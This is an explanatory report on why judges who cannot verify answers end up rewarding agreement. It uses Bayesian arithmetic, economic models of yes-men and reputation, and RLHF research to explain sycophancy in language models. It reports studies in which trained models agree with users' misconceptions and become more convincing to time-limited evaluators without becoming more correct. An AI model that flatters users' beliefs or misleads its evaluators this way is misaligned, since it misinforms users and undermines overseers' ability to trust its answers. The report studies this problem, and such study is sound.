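# Why a judge who cannot verify answers rewards agreement

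## What it means to judge an answer you cannot check

People often have to score answers they cannot check. A patient decides whether to trust a doctor's explanation, and a manager grades an analyst's forecast years before anyone knows the outcome. In this report, the judge is whoever scores the answer, and the answerer is whoever gives it and gains from a high score. A judge who cannot check an answer can still estimate how likely it is to be correct, and that estimate depends partly on what the judge already believed. Economists and AI researchers have both asked whether such a judge ends up rewarding agreement. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for moving an answer toward what the listener believes and away from what the answerer's own evidence supports.

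*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which crowd-workers judged replies without using the internet or any other fact-checking tool. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as that Salieri poisoned Mozart and that drinking a lot of milk causes osteoporosis. For each one, a user states the misconception and asks an AI assistant for a comment, and a crowd-worker chooses between two replies. One corrects the user and explains the error. The other agrees with the user and is written to persuade, having been chosen from 4,096 versions because an automated judge scored it highest. A worker who knows how Mozart died can choose easily, but one who only half remembers a film about the two composers has to rely on that memory and on the replies themselves, both of which are fluent.

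The crowd-workers mostly preferred the correct reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The researchers ranked difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, a language model, assigned to each misconception, so the harder ones are roughly the ones that sound true.

Lay readers of medical advice can tell whether it is easy to understand, but usually not whether it is accurate. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that patients had posted on a telemedicine site, had a language model answer them, and asked four physicians to grade the model's answers for accuracy. Across the experiments, 300 members of the public then evaluated answers from the model and from doctors. They rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. In one experiment, participants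 also guessed who had written each answer. They were right about half the time, though their average confidence was near 4 on a 5-point scale. The same participants found the model's answers easier to understand than the doctors', whether or not the model's answers were accurate.

To verify, or check, an answer is to find out whether it is correct without relying on what the judge already believed about it. A judge can do this by looking up the composer's death in a reliable reference work, or by running a piece of code. Rereading the answer more carefully does not count as verification, and neither does asking a colleague who learned the same things at the same school.

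### How judges' scores train a language model

The scores matter more when an answerer learns from them, as language models do. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a model that can already follow instructions and uses people's judgements to train it further, in a fixed series of steps.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for this kind of training. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine replies give 36). A preference label records which answer in a pair the judge preferred, but not whether either answer was correct. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often merely better than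 the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labels. It assigns each answer a number r, and the training fits those numbers to the rule

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one to the other. If 60% of judges prefer A, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the difference is about 0.41. The reward model then replaces the judge. Its only information about which answers are good comes from the labels and its earlier training.

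In the last stage the language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more frequent. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with an idealised form of this stage that has an exact solution. For two competing answers it comes to

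odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × reward gap),

where β stands for the strength of the optimisation. Suppose the model starts out giving A and B equally often, and 60% of judges prefer A. With β = 1 the trained model gives A 60% of the time. With β = 5 the odds become 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6 to 1, and the model gives A 88% of the time. A mild preference among judges has become a strong habit in the answerer. Real training only approximates this solution, but the direction of the effect is the same: whatever tends to raise the reward becomes more common.

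RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a check such as a unit test or an answer key. Developers can use it for much of mathematics and programming, where such checks exist. For a question about diet or the causes of a war, they still depend largely on somebody's judgement.

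### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is probability theory's standard account of how a judge should combine an earlier belief with new information. The prior is the probability the judge gives a claim before seeing the answer, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood connects the two, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* describes it as the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the data. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood of the data if the claim is true divided by their likelihood if it is false. Under the rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

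Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* illustrates this with a medical test. One patient in five has a disease, so the prior odds are 1:4. Sick patients are three times as likely as healthy ones to turn a tongue depressor black. Multiplying 1:4 by 3:1 gives 3:4, so a patient who turns it black has a 3/7 (43%) chance of being sick.

The same arithmetic applies to the rater who reads that milk causes osteoporosis. Suppose the rater gives the claim a prior of 20%, and a reply like the one defending it would appear three times as often if the claim were true. The posterior is again 43%. A second rater, who grew up hearing the claim and gives it a prior of 80%, goes from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 12 to 1, or 92%. Both raters reasoned correctly and gave the reply the same weight. If each scores it by how likely it is to be correct, the first gives it a poor mark and the second an excellent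 one, entirely because of what they believed before reading it. A score that equals the judge's posterior, or rises with it, is a plausibility score.

### Why a judge may score agreement highly

High marks for agreement can have different causes, which call for different remedies. The simplest cause is a mistake, as when a tired rater misreads a reply or clicks the wrong button. Raters often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports only about 63% agreement between the crowdworkers who labelled the data and researchers at Anthropic, which ran the project. Some of that disagreement comes from differences in taste, and some from error. Random errors are label noise, which favours each answer equally often and averages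 out over many judgements.

Errors that many judges share do not average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may be biased in the same direction, in which case comparing their ratings will not reveal the bias. A false belief that most raters picked up from the same popular source would have the same effect. High agreement among raters is therefore no evidence against shared error.

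A judge may also simply enjoy agreement, or prefer a reply that seems supportive of the user.

The remaining cause, a correct inference from limited information, is what makes the problem hard. Even a judge who reads attentively, has no vanity and wants only to reward correct answers has only the posterior to go on. A match with a reasonably reliable belief is some evidence that an answer is correct, so the judge is right to give the matching answer a higher score. More labels would correct for random slips, and stricter instructions might restrain a judge who likes flattery, but this judge is making no mistake for either to fix.

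Bai and colleagues' project shows that instructions do little when nobody checks the replies. They told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only replies that were helpful and honest, but did not expect much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking. "Cannot check" should therefore include judges who could check but lack the time or the habit. The evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), for example, had three to ten minutes per answer, and training made the model's answers more convincing but no more correct.

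### The judge's belief and the user's stated view

The inference just described concerns agreement with the judge, whereas most discussion of sycophancy concerns agreement with the user who asked the question, often a different person. Customers wrote most of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used, while contractors ranked the replies. In Bai and colleagues' project, the same crowdworker wrote the message and chose between the answers. Users also act as judges when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, recount that OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic model update and blamed the sycophancy partly on giving these ratings too much weight.

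A rater who scores answers by plausibility rewards agreement with the rater's own beliefs, which may differ from the user's. Suppose a user writes that Salieri poisoned Mozart, and the rater is a different person who regards the story as a legend. The rater prefers an answer that corrects the user, so the model learns to contradict the user. The rater will favour the user's mistake only if the rater shares it, which happens often when the mistake is widespread and nearly always when the rater is the user.

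Shapira and colleagues call a rater's preference for answers that match the rater's own belief "self-agreement". They conjecture that a model becomes more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and labels the replies. Lambert lists this arrangement among the field's open questions and notes that it is hard to change in long conversations, because someone has to choose a reply in real time to continue, and that is naturally the person who wrote the last message.

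Existing data do not show how much of the effect is self-agreement. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' project and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply the crowdworker chose, although truthfulness also counted in a reply's favour. But the crowdworker in that project was also the user, so the result fits two explanations equally well: people enjoyed hearing their opinions repeated, or they found the matching reply more believable.

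### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The judge cannot check whether the answer is correct.
2. A judge who wants to reward correct answers must therefore score them by how plausible they are.
3. Plausibility is the judge's posterior, and the posterior depends on the prior.
4. An answer that agrees with the judge's belief therefore gets a higher score than an equally well-argued answer that contradicts it.
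5. The answerer therefore gains by agreeing, even where its own evidence points the other way.
6. More careful judges and cleaner labels leave steps 2 to 5 as they were, so only verification removes the gain.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. Step 4 holds only if the judge's beliefs are right more often than chance, and step 5 holds only if the answerer can guess those beliefs. None of the steps requires the answerer to be a machine. Cheng and Reshidi trace a closely related argument to the economist Canice Prendergast, who argued in 1993 that employees whose pay depends on a superior's subjective evaluation have an incentive to conform to the superior's opinion.

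Step 6 is the contested one. Some researchers look for a remedy in better labels or in a correction to the reward learned from them. Shapira and colleagues, for example, derive a penalty for endorsing a user's false belief. Others hold that a scoring rule can reward truth without any checking, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a reward computed entirely from the model's own outputs reduced sycophancy. Cheng and Reshidi challenge the step for the opposite reason, that checking may not be enough. In their model of a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised, no pattern of checking by users makes truthful answers the company's best policy.

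## Why agreement counts as evidence of correctness

Suppose a judge thinks the answer to a question is 70% likely to be "yes". An answerer who gets 80% of such questions right, whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", then gives an answer. The judge cannot check the answer and wants to score it by its chance of being correct.

If the judge's 70% is well founded, then out of 100 questions of this kind, the correct answer is "yes" for 70 and "no" for 30. The answerer gets four-fifths of each group right.

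| | Truth is "yes" | Truth is "no" | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerer says "yes" | 56 | 6 | 62 | 90% |
| Answerer says "no" | 14 | 24 | 38 | 63% |

So "yes" should score 0.90 and "no" 0.63, even though the answerer is equally skilled and honest in both cases. Bayes' rule gives the same figures. For "yes", multiplying prior odds of 7:3 by a likelihood ratio of 4:1 gives 28:3. For "no", multiplying 3:7 by 4:1 gives 12:7.

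A judge who hears "no" changes their mind, raising the probability of "no" from 30% to 63%. The judge is still right to score that answer below one that confirmed the original belief.

The gap between the scores for agreeing and disagreeing narrows as the answerer becomes more reliable. If the answerer is right 95% of the time, agreeing scores 0.98 and disagreeing scores 0.89. If the answerer is right 60% of the time, the scores are 0.78 and 0.39, and a "no" is too weak as evidence to change the judge's mind. But as long as the answerer can be wrong and the judge leans one way, agreement scores higher.

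The problem is worse when a judge compares two answers side by side. If two equally reliable answerers work separately and reach opposite answers, their evidence cancels out, and the judge returns to the original 70% belief in "yes". A judge who wants to pick the correct answer should therefore pick "yes" every time.

### What a judge loses by ignoring the prior

A judge who uses the prior, giving the two answers 0.90 and 0.63, is more accurate than one who tries to be fair by ignoring it and giving every answer 0.8, the answerer's overall success rate. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the judge's score and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Over the 100 questions, the average squared error is 0.143 for the judge who uses the prior and 0.160 for the judge who always gives 0.8. This is an instance of a general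 result. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, note that when people know how good their evidence is, updating by Bayes' rule minimises the expected squared error of their beliefs.

The advantage depends on the judge's 70% being roughly right. If "yes" were true for only half of such questions, the scores of 0.90 and 0.63 would have an average squared error of 0.180, and the judge would do better to give 0.8 every time. The two approaches do equally well when "yes" is true for about 61% of the questions. Ignoring their own opinion can therefore help an overconfident judge, but it can only make a well-calibrated judge's scores worse.

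### Agreement over many questions

Judges often see a long run of answers from the same person, and may want to know how good that person is. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, set out how agreement can stand in for an answer key. Let the judge be right with probability a and the answerer, independently, with probability b. On a yes/no question they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

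P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Suppose a judge answers a two-choice question correctly with probability a, an answerer does so with probability b, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which equals (1 − a) + (2a − 1)b. This increases with b only if a is more than one half, so better answerers agree with the judge more often only if the judge does better than chance.

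| Judge right | Agreement with an answerer right 80% of the time | Agreement with an answerer right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 44% | 48% |

A judge who is right 70% of the time agrees more often with the more accurate of the two answerers, but a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. A judge who guesses agrees equally often with both, and a judge who is wrong more often than right agrees more often with the less accurate one.

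Learning from agreement is also slow. The judge needs about 300 answers from each person for the 8-point difference to be twice its standard error. With an answer key, 40 would be enough. As Pescetelli and Yeung point out, the raw agreement rate also understates a competent answerer's accuracy unless the judge is never wrong. The answerer who is right 80% of the time agrees with this judge only 62% of the time. A judge who knows their own accuracy can correct for this by solving the formula for b.

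Judges can learn more from the same answers by considering how sure they were of their own answer to each question. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do this, and tested the idea in experiments. A judge who is certain of an answer can be equally certain that anyone who disagrees is wrong, but a disagreement over a near-guess is only weak evidence about whether either party is right. In the formula, the multiplier 2a − 1 is 0.1 when the judge is 55% sure and 0.9 when the judge is 95% sure.

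### Shared mistakes and copied answers

The formula also assumes that the judge and answerer make their mistakes independently. Suppose that on one question in five both repeat what they read in the same popular book, which is right 70% of the time. On the other questions they answer independently, and the answerer is right 60% of the time. The answerer's overall accuracy is 62%, but the judge agrees with it on 63% of questions, slightly more often than the judge would agree with an independent answerer who was right 80% of the time. A judge who did not know they shared a source would rank the weaker answerer higher.

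A small shared slant misleads a judge most when the judge knows little. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024), people never learn the truth about the topics in the news. They judge a source by how closely its reports correlate with their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe is unbiased. If the source's errors are independent of the judge's, that correlation equals the source's correlation with the truth multiplied by the judge's own. When a judge's reasoning has a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth, a perfect source will show a correlation of 0.10 with that reasoning, and a mediocre source, whose correlation with the truth is 0.5, will show 0.05. If the mediocre source shares the judge's slant and this adds another 0.05, it looks perfect. For a judge whose own correlation with the truth is 0.8, the same slant would raise the mediocre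 source only from 0.40 to 0.45, well below the 0.80 of a perfect source. Gentzkow and his co-authors find that people with small biases can come to trust unreliable sources on their own side more than accurate neutral ones.

The answerer must also not know what the judge thinks, or at least must not act on it. Suppose the judge who gives "yes" 70% asks an answerer who knows this and repeats the judge's view half the time. A "yes" is then only 1.5 times as likely when it is true as when it is false, instead of four times, so the judge should raise the probability of "yes" to 0.78 rather than 0.90. If the answerer always repeats the judge's view, "yes" is no evidence and the judge should stay at 0.70. A "no" from the answerer who copies half the time still has a 0.63 probability of being correct, because an answerer never says "no" when copying this judge.

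### Numerical estimates

When the answers are estimates of a quantity, the judge may reward agreement heavily or not at all, depending on what the judge thinks the reported number represents. The calculation below is this report's own.

A judge expects a building job to take 100 days, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 10 days. The answerer has a separate measurement of the job's length, also with a standard deviation of 10 days. The judge wants to score the answerer's report by its expected squared error, where lower is better.

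Suppose first that the answerer passes on the measurement untouched, as an instrument would. The judge's belief and the measurement are equally precise, so on hearing 120 the judge settles halfway, at 110. The remaining uncertainty has a variance of 50. The report's expected squared error is that variance plus the squared distance between the report and the judge's new estimate, which comes to

50 + (report − 100)² / 4.

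A report of 100 has an expected squared error of 50, a report of 120 has 150, and a report of 140 has 450. In general, with prior mean μ, prior variance τ² and measurement variance σ², the expected squared error of a report x is

τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²) + (σ²/(τ² + σ²))² (x − μ)².

It grows with the square of the distance from what the judge expected.

Now suppose that the answerer also started out expecting 100 days, with the same uncertainty, and reports an honest best estimate. After a measurement of 140, this answerer reports 120. The judge can work back from 120 to 140, combine that with the prior, and arrive at 120 too. The expected squared error is 50, and it would be the same for a report of 100, 160 or any other number, so agreeing with the judge's initial expectation gives a report no advantage.

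The judge in this second case treats the answerer as what the philosopher Adam Elga calls an expert. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Elga gives the example of a weather forecaster whose stated probability of rain he adopts, whatever it is. Formally, P(H | the adviser has probability function P′) = P′(H). Elga thinks such complete deference is rarely reasonable. He would not follow a forecaster who was confident that it would rain eggplants, and he would not defer completely if he had been seeding the clouds without her knowledge.

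A judge again has reason to reward agreement when it has relevant information that the answerer lacks. Suppose the judge has a further measurement of 120 days, as precise as the answerer's, which the answerer has not seen. An honest best estimate of 120 then has an expected squared error of 33, compared with 78 for an estimate of 100. A judge without such information can still reward agreement by mistake if it reads a best estimate as a raw measurement. It then counts the shared prior twice and marks down a report of 120 that is as good as any other.

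The exemption does not extend to yes/no questions. An answerer who shares the judge's 70% prior for "yes" and has evidence that is right 80% of the time will be 90% sure when answering "yes" and 63% sure when answering "no". A judge who defers completely will therefore score "yes" higher. Under the bell-curve assumptions, how surprising a measurement is affects the estimate but not its uncertainty, whereas on a yes/no question, evidence against the prior leaves both the answerer and the judge less sure than evidence for it would.

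### Should judges set their own view aside?

Marking an answer down because it contradicts one's own opinion is suspect when that opinion is what's in dispute. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen defends a principle he calls Independence, which says that a person deciding how much weight to give someone else's belief about a claim should not rely on the reasoning behind their own belief about it. Otherwise a layman could dismiss any number of experts by reasoning that he is right, so they must be wrong. In Christensen's example, two friends with equally good records divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The friend who got $43 should not remain much more confident in that answer than in $45.

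Elga reaches a similar conclusion by imagining two friends who start out regarding each other as equally good judges, then watch a long series of horse races without ever learning the official results. If one friend were entitled to be 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed, then after enough disagreements that friend could conclude that the other had made most of the mistakes and was the worse judge. Elga thinks it absurd that comparing opinions alone could establish this, and concludes that each friend should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own.

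This objection does not affect the scores of 0.90 and 0.63, because a judge can work them out without looking at the question. Suppose someone knows only that the judge is right 70% of the time and the answerer, independently, 80% of the time. If their answers match, the chance that the answerer is right is 90%. If they differ, it is 63%. Giving both opinions equal weight still rewards agreement. When two people are each right 70% of the time, each has a 50% chance of being right when they disagree, as Elga requires, but an 84% chance when they agree. Christensen accepts that if his reliable friend also gets $43, he should become more confident of that answer.

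Christensen discusses an objection to Independence from Thomas Kelly, who imagines two equally able people with the same evidence. One correctly gives a claim a 20% chance and the other mistakenly gives it 80%. If they must split the difference at 50%, Kelly argues, the evidence they started with no longer seems to count. Christensen replies that the mistaken person is still at fault for misreading the evidence. This dispute matters less for scoring answers than one might expect, because if Kelly is right, a judge may sometimes rely on their own reasoning more than a record of accuracy alone would allow, which only helps answers that match it.

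Judges who are extremely sure of their answer can also discount a contrary one without begging the question. In another of Christensen's restaurant cases, he has worked out the bill several times on paper and on a calculator, and his friend still gives a different figure. He may suspect that she is joking or unwell, because he can rule those things out for himself but not for her. He could have planned to reason this way before seeing the bill, so he isn't assuming that his own figure is right.

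### What disagreement shows about the answerer

The objection has more force when a judge uses disagreement to decide how competent the answerer is. The agreement formula gives the same result if a and b are swapped. An agreement rate of 54% fits a judge who is right 70% of the time and an answerer who is right 60% of the time, but it fits the reverse equally well. The judge therefore cannot tell from a low agreement rate which of them is at fault. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) makes the related point that if I treat both of us as instruments, I seem to need some prior reason to trust my own reading over yours.

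When someone has good reason to trust his own source, repeated disagreement can show that the other source is unreliable. Christensen imagines that 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate, the other 1% are only 1% accurate, and he has good reason to believe his own is one of the accurate ones. When a stranger's almanac contradicts it on one fact, his confidence in his own should fall sharply. If the two disagree about all 17 facts he looks up, he should conclude that the stranger's almanac is bad and trust his own again. For yes/no facts and independent mistakes, one disagreement lowers his confidence in the disputed fact from 98% to 60% and raises the chance that the stranger's almanac is bad from 1% to 20%. A second disagreement raises that chance to 86%.

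People seldom have such a neutral reason to trust themselves on politics and morals. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and most of the questions connected with it. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about those other questions, so she does not regard Beth as equally reliable on abortion. Elga accepts that, as a result, people will in practice defer most to advisers who already share their views on related matters. He argues that if Ann set aside everything in dispute, she would have no definite opinion of Beth's judgement left. Christensen doubts this because Ann would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. Christensen's argument is stronger, but what Ann would still know is weak evidence about who is right on abortion.

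Bayesian models of source reliability treat the question of the answerer's competence and the question of the answer's truth together. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, studied how test results support a hypothesis when the instrument is not fully reliable. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, describe the pair's basic model. A source is either perfectly reliable or no better than a coin, and the judge does not know which. If h is the prior probability of what the source reports, and t the judge's trust that the source is reliable, then after one report

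new trust = ht / (ht + (1 − t)/2).

The running example fits this model with t = 0.6, since a source that is perfect with probability 0.6 and otherwise tosses a coin is right 80% of the time. A "yes" raises the judge's trust from 0.60 to 0.68. A "no" lowers it to 0.47, but the judge still comes to believe the answer, because the judge's belief in "no" rises to 63%. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether people revise their trust in this way in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) use the same inference in *Media Bias and Reputation* to explain why newspapers might slant their reports. A reader who thinks cold fusion very unlikely will think less of a newspaper that announces it.

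Revising trust like this may bring little benefit. Merdes and colleagues simulated judges who each received ten reports from one source about a single claim. Some revised their trust after every report, using either Bovens and Hartmann's model or one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a source can also be systematically wrong. Others assumed throughout that the source was right about two-thirds of the time. When all the judges began undecided about the claim, the two groups ended with almost equally accurate beliefs. None of the judges coped with a source that consistently said the opposite of the truth. Supplying the true base rate as a prior improved the estimates of trust much more than it improved beliefs about the claim. When that base rate was extreme, the judges who revised their trust nearly ignored the reports.

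This problem arises when a judge uses the same belief twice, first to score an answer and then to decide how much the next report should count. The first use alone does not cause it, since the judges with fixed trust also combined each report with what they already believed, as the judge who gives 0.90 and 0.63 does.

Judging sources by whether they agree with you can also drive people apart. In Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow's 2024 simulations, groups of judges received evidence about a claim that every judge initially considered 50% likely to be true. When judges revised their trust in sources by how well reports matched their beliefs, some groups split, with some members almost certain that the claim was true and others almost certain that it was false, although every judge was trying only to be accurate. No group split this way when the judges did not communicate and kept their trust fixed.

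The alternative is to estimate reliability from outcomes. For example, the developer of a pregnancy test can compare its results with who turns out to be pregnant. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, compare this method with revising trust by expectation. Using outcomes requires that someone can observe them, preferably many times, which is impossible for a witness who testifies once about an event that nobody else saw.

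## How a fair judge gives the answerer a reason to agree

In the running example, the judge is right to score "yes" at 0.90 and "no" at 0.63. Suppose the answerer wants a high score and knows which way the judge leans. If its evidence points to "no", an honest answer earns 0.63, but "yes" earns 0.90 as long as the judge assumes the answerer is honest. An answerer with that evidence who shares the judge's prior would think "yes" only 37% likely to be correct, but would still score higher by saying it.

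### Paying an employee by closeness to the boss's estimate

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied this incentive in firms where supervisors evaluate employees by their own judgement. *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about the paper, sets out the basic model. A boss needs to know some number X, such as how long a building job will take. An employee can investigate and produce an estimate S, whose error shrinks the harder the employee works. The boss also has an estimate, B, with a larger error, and nobody will ever learn more about X than these two estimates reveal. The boss can therefore encourage careful work only by paying the employee more the closer S is to B.

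Paying by closeness does reward work. If the two errors are independent, the expected squared gap between the estimates is

expected (S − B)² = variance of the employee's error + variance of the boss's error.

The employee can't reduce the boss's error but can reduce their own. Suppose the boss's error has a standard deviation of 10 days and the employee's has a standard deviation of 5 days. The expected squared gap between their estimates is 100 + 25 = 125. If the employee works harder and cuts their standard deviation to 3 days, the expected squared gap falls to 100 + 9 = 109.

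The trouble starts when the employee can also find out what the boss thinks. Suppose a remark over lunch reveals the boss's estimate to within a standard deviation of 5 days. The employee now has two figures, and the best way to combine them depends on the goal.

| Employee's goal | Weight on own estimate | Weight on the hint | Typical error about the job | Typical distance from the boss's estimate |
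|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the job's length right | 5/6 | 1/6 | 4.6 days | 9.4 days |
| Get the highest pay | 1/6 | 5/6 | 9.4 days | 4.6 days |

The hint is good for predicting what the boss thinks, but it is a poor guide to the job because it contains the boss's error as well as its own. An employee who wants to be paid well therefore reports a figure about twice as far from the truth as the best one they could give.

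The employee also has little reason left to investigate. Cutting the error from 5 days to 3 used to reduce the expected squared gap by 16, but with the hint it reduces it by only 0.5. The boss, too, learns almost nothing. Even a boss who knew exactly how the employee had mixed the two figures, and corrected for it as well as possible, would have a typical error of 9.3 days, compared with 10 days at the start and 4.5 if the employee had simply reported S.

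Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest. An employee on a flat salary gains nothing by guessing the boss's opinion or by working harder, so the firm has to trade effort against honesty. In Prendergast's model, the incentive to conform makes the firm less efficient even when employees don't mind risk, whereas a common explanation for weak incentive pay is that employees dislike risky incomes. The incentive to conform also probably leads to more centralised decisions.

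A low value of β, the strength of the optimisation, is the nearest thing in RLHF to a flat salary. A model trained with a low β stays close to where it started, so it picks up less of the judges' bias and also less of what they know.

Nyman and Cummins's *Yes-Men in Tournaments* studies employees who compete for promotion. As in Prendergast's model, employees become yes men when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. But while Prendergast's remedy is weaker incentives, the firm in this model may respond with stronger ones, such as a larger raise for whoever wins the promotion. Prendergast's remedy therefore depends on how the firm hands out rewards.

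Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that private firms which rely on yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government, where no market provides feedback. Competition may well limit the damage. But the boss can't learn from a year-end loss which employee slanted which estimate, and the loss may come long after the boss has had to set everyone's pay. Block also relies on information from outside the firm about who was right, which the boss in the model lacks.

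Many real bosses make their opinions obvious, although the model implies that they should hide them until the employee has reported. *Why Yes Men* suggests that they do this because most bosses have bosses too. A senior manager who can't check a junior manager's opinions may compare them with those of the junior manager's staff. The junior manager then looks better if the staff agree, and so has a reason to let them know what to say. In that case the junior manager is the staff's judge but also an answerer to the senior manager, and both the junior manager and the staff gain from agreement.

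### Protecting a reputation for accuracy

An answerer who wants a reputation for accuracy can have the same incentive without a pay contract. The previous section mentioned a reader who thinks less of a newspaper for announcing cold fusion. Gentzkow and Shapiro work out what the newspaper will do if it expects this reaction.

Their model has a news source as the answerer and its readers as the judges. The truth is either "yes" or "no", and readers give "yes" a probability θ, which is 0.7 in the running example. They have to act on the question and benefit only if their action matches the truth. High-quality sources always know the truth and report it. Normal sources have evidence that is right with probability π, here 0.8, and can report either answer whatever their evidence shows. Each source knows its own type, but readers don't, and in this example they start by thinking the two types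 equally likely. Readers' trust in a source is the probability they give to it being high quality. Every source wants as much trust as possible, since readers will pay more for future reports from a source they trust. In the simplest version, readers have only the report itself to judge the source by.

Suppose first that normal sources report their evidence honestly. How much a "yes" should raise the readers' trust depends on the likelihood ratio

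P("yes" | high quality) / P("yes" | normal) = θ / (θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)).

A high-quality source says "yes" 70% of the time, because "yes" is true that often. A normal source says "yes" 62% of the time, as in the table at the start of the previous section. The ratio is 0.70/0.62, or 1.13, so a "yes" raises trust from 0.50 to 0.53. For "no" the ratio is 0.30/0.38, or 0.79, so trust falls from 0.50 to 0.44.

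The "yes" ratio is above 1 because the top of the fraction exceeds the bottom by (2θ − 1)(1 − π). This difference is positive whenever readers lean towards "yes" and normal sources sometimes make mistakes. When "yes" is usually true, most mistakes are wrong "no" answers. Out of 100 questions, a normal source wrongly says "no" 14 times and wrongly says "yes" 6 times, so a "no" suggests that the source makes mistakes.

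Under these conditions, a normal source with evidence for "no" will have trust of 0.44 if it reports that evidence and 0.53 if it says "yes", so it says "yes". Honest reporting by normal sources is therefore not what economists call an equilibrium, a state in which nobody can gain by behaving differently while everyone else's behaviour and expectations stay the same.

Normal sources also can't all say "yes" every time. If they did, only a high-quality source would ever say "no", so readers would completely trust any source that said it. Normal sources would then want to say "no" as well.

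| What normal sources do | How often they say "yes" | Trust after "yes" | Trust after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report their evidence | 62% | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Say "yes" for 21% of their evidence for "no" | 70% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always say "yes" | 100% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The equilibrium lies between these extremes, where both reports earn the same trust. For that to happen, normal sources have to say "yes" exactly as often as high-quality ones do, which is 70% of the time. They already have evidence for "yes" 62% of the time, so they need another 8 percentage points from the 38% of cases in which their evidence says "no". They therefore misreport 8/38, or about 21%, of their contrary evidence. In general the share is

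(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / (θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π).

The share of contrary evidence that normal sources misreport grows as readers become more confident, from 9% when θ is 0.6 to 29% when θ is 0.75. It shrinks as normal sources become more accurate, to 6% if they are right 95% of the time and θ is still 0.7. The proportion of high-quality sources makes no difference. Even if only one source in a thousand were high quality, normal sources would misreport 21% of their contrary evidence to resemble that source.

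The 21% figure is the best case, because normal sources reveal less in other equilibria. In one of them, they ignore their evidence and say "yes" at random 70% of the time, which makes them right on only 58% of questions. Gentzkow and Shapiro have a good reason to focus on the most informative equilibrium. If there is even a slight chance that readers will learn the truth, the model has only one equilibrium, which approaches the most informative one as that chance shrinks to zero. They also assume that high-quality sources are always honest. Without that assumption, several equilibria are possible, but only the one with honest high-quality sources passes their stability test.

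### Who loses when sources misreport

The readers in this model want only the truth, and the misreporting hurts them. A normal source's reports are right 78% of the time in equilibrium, compared with 80% under honest reporting. Readers who follow their source without knowing its type make the right choice about 89% of the time instead of 90%. Under honest reporting, they could also learn a little about the source's quality from each report. In equilibrium they learn nothing about it, because both types say "yes" equally often.

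Sources can lose from misreporting too. Readers would pay more for honest reports, but a normal source can't earn that money just by being honest, because readers who see an unwelcome report can't tell honesty from incompetence. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that if high-quality sources are rare enough, a source would be strictly better off if something forced it to tell the truth. A single report then has little effect on reputation, so the higher price for honest reports outweighs anything the source gains by misreporting.

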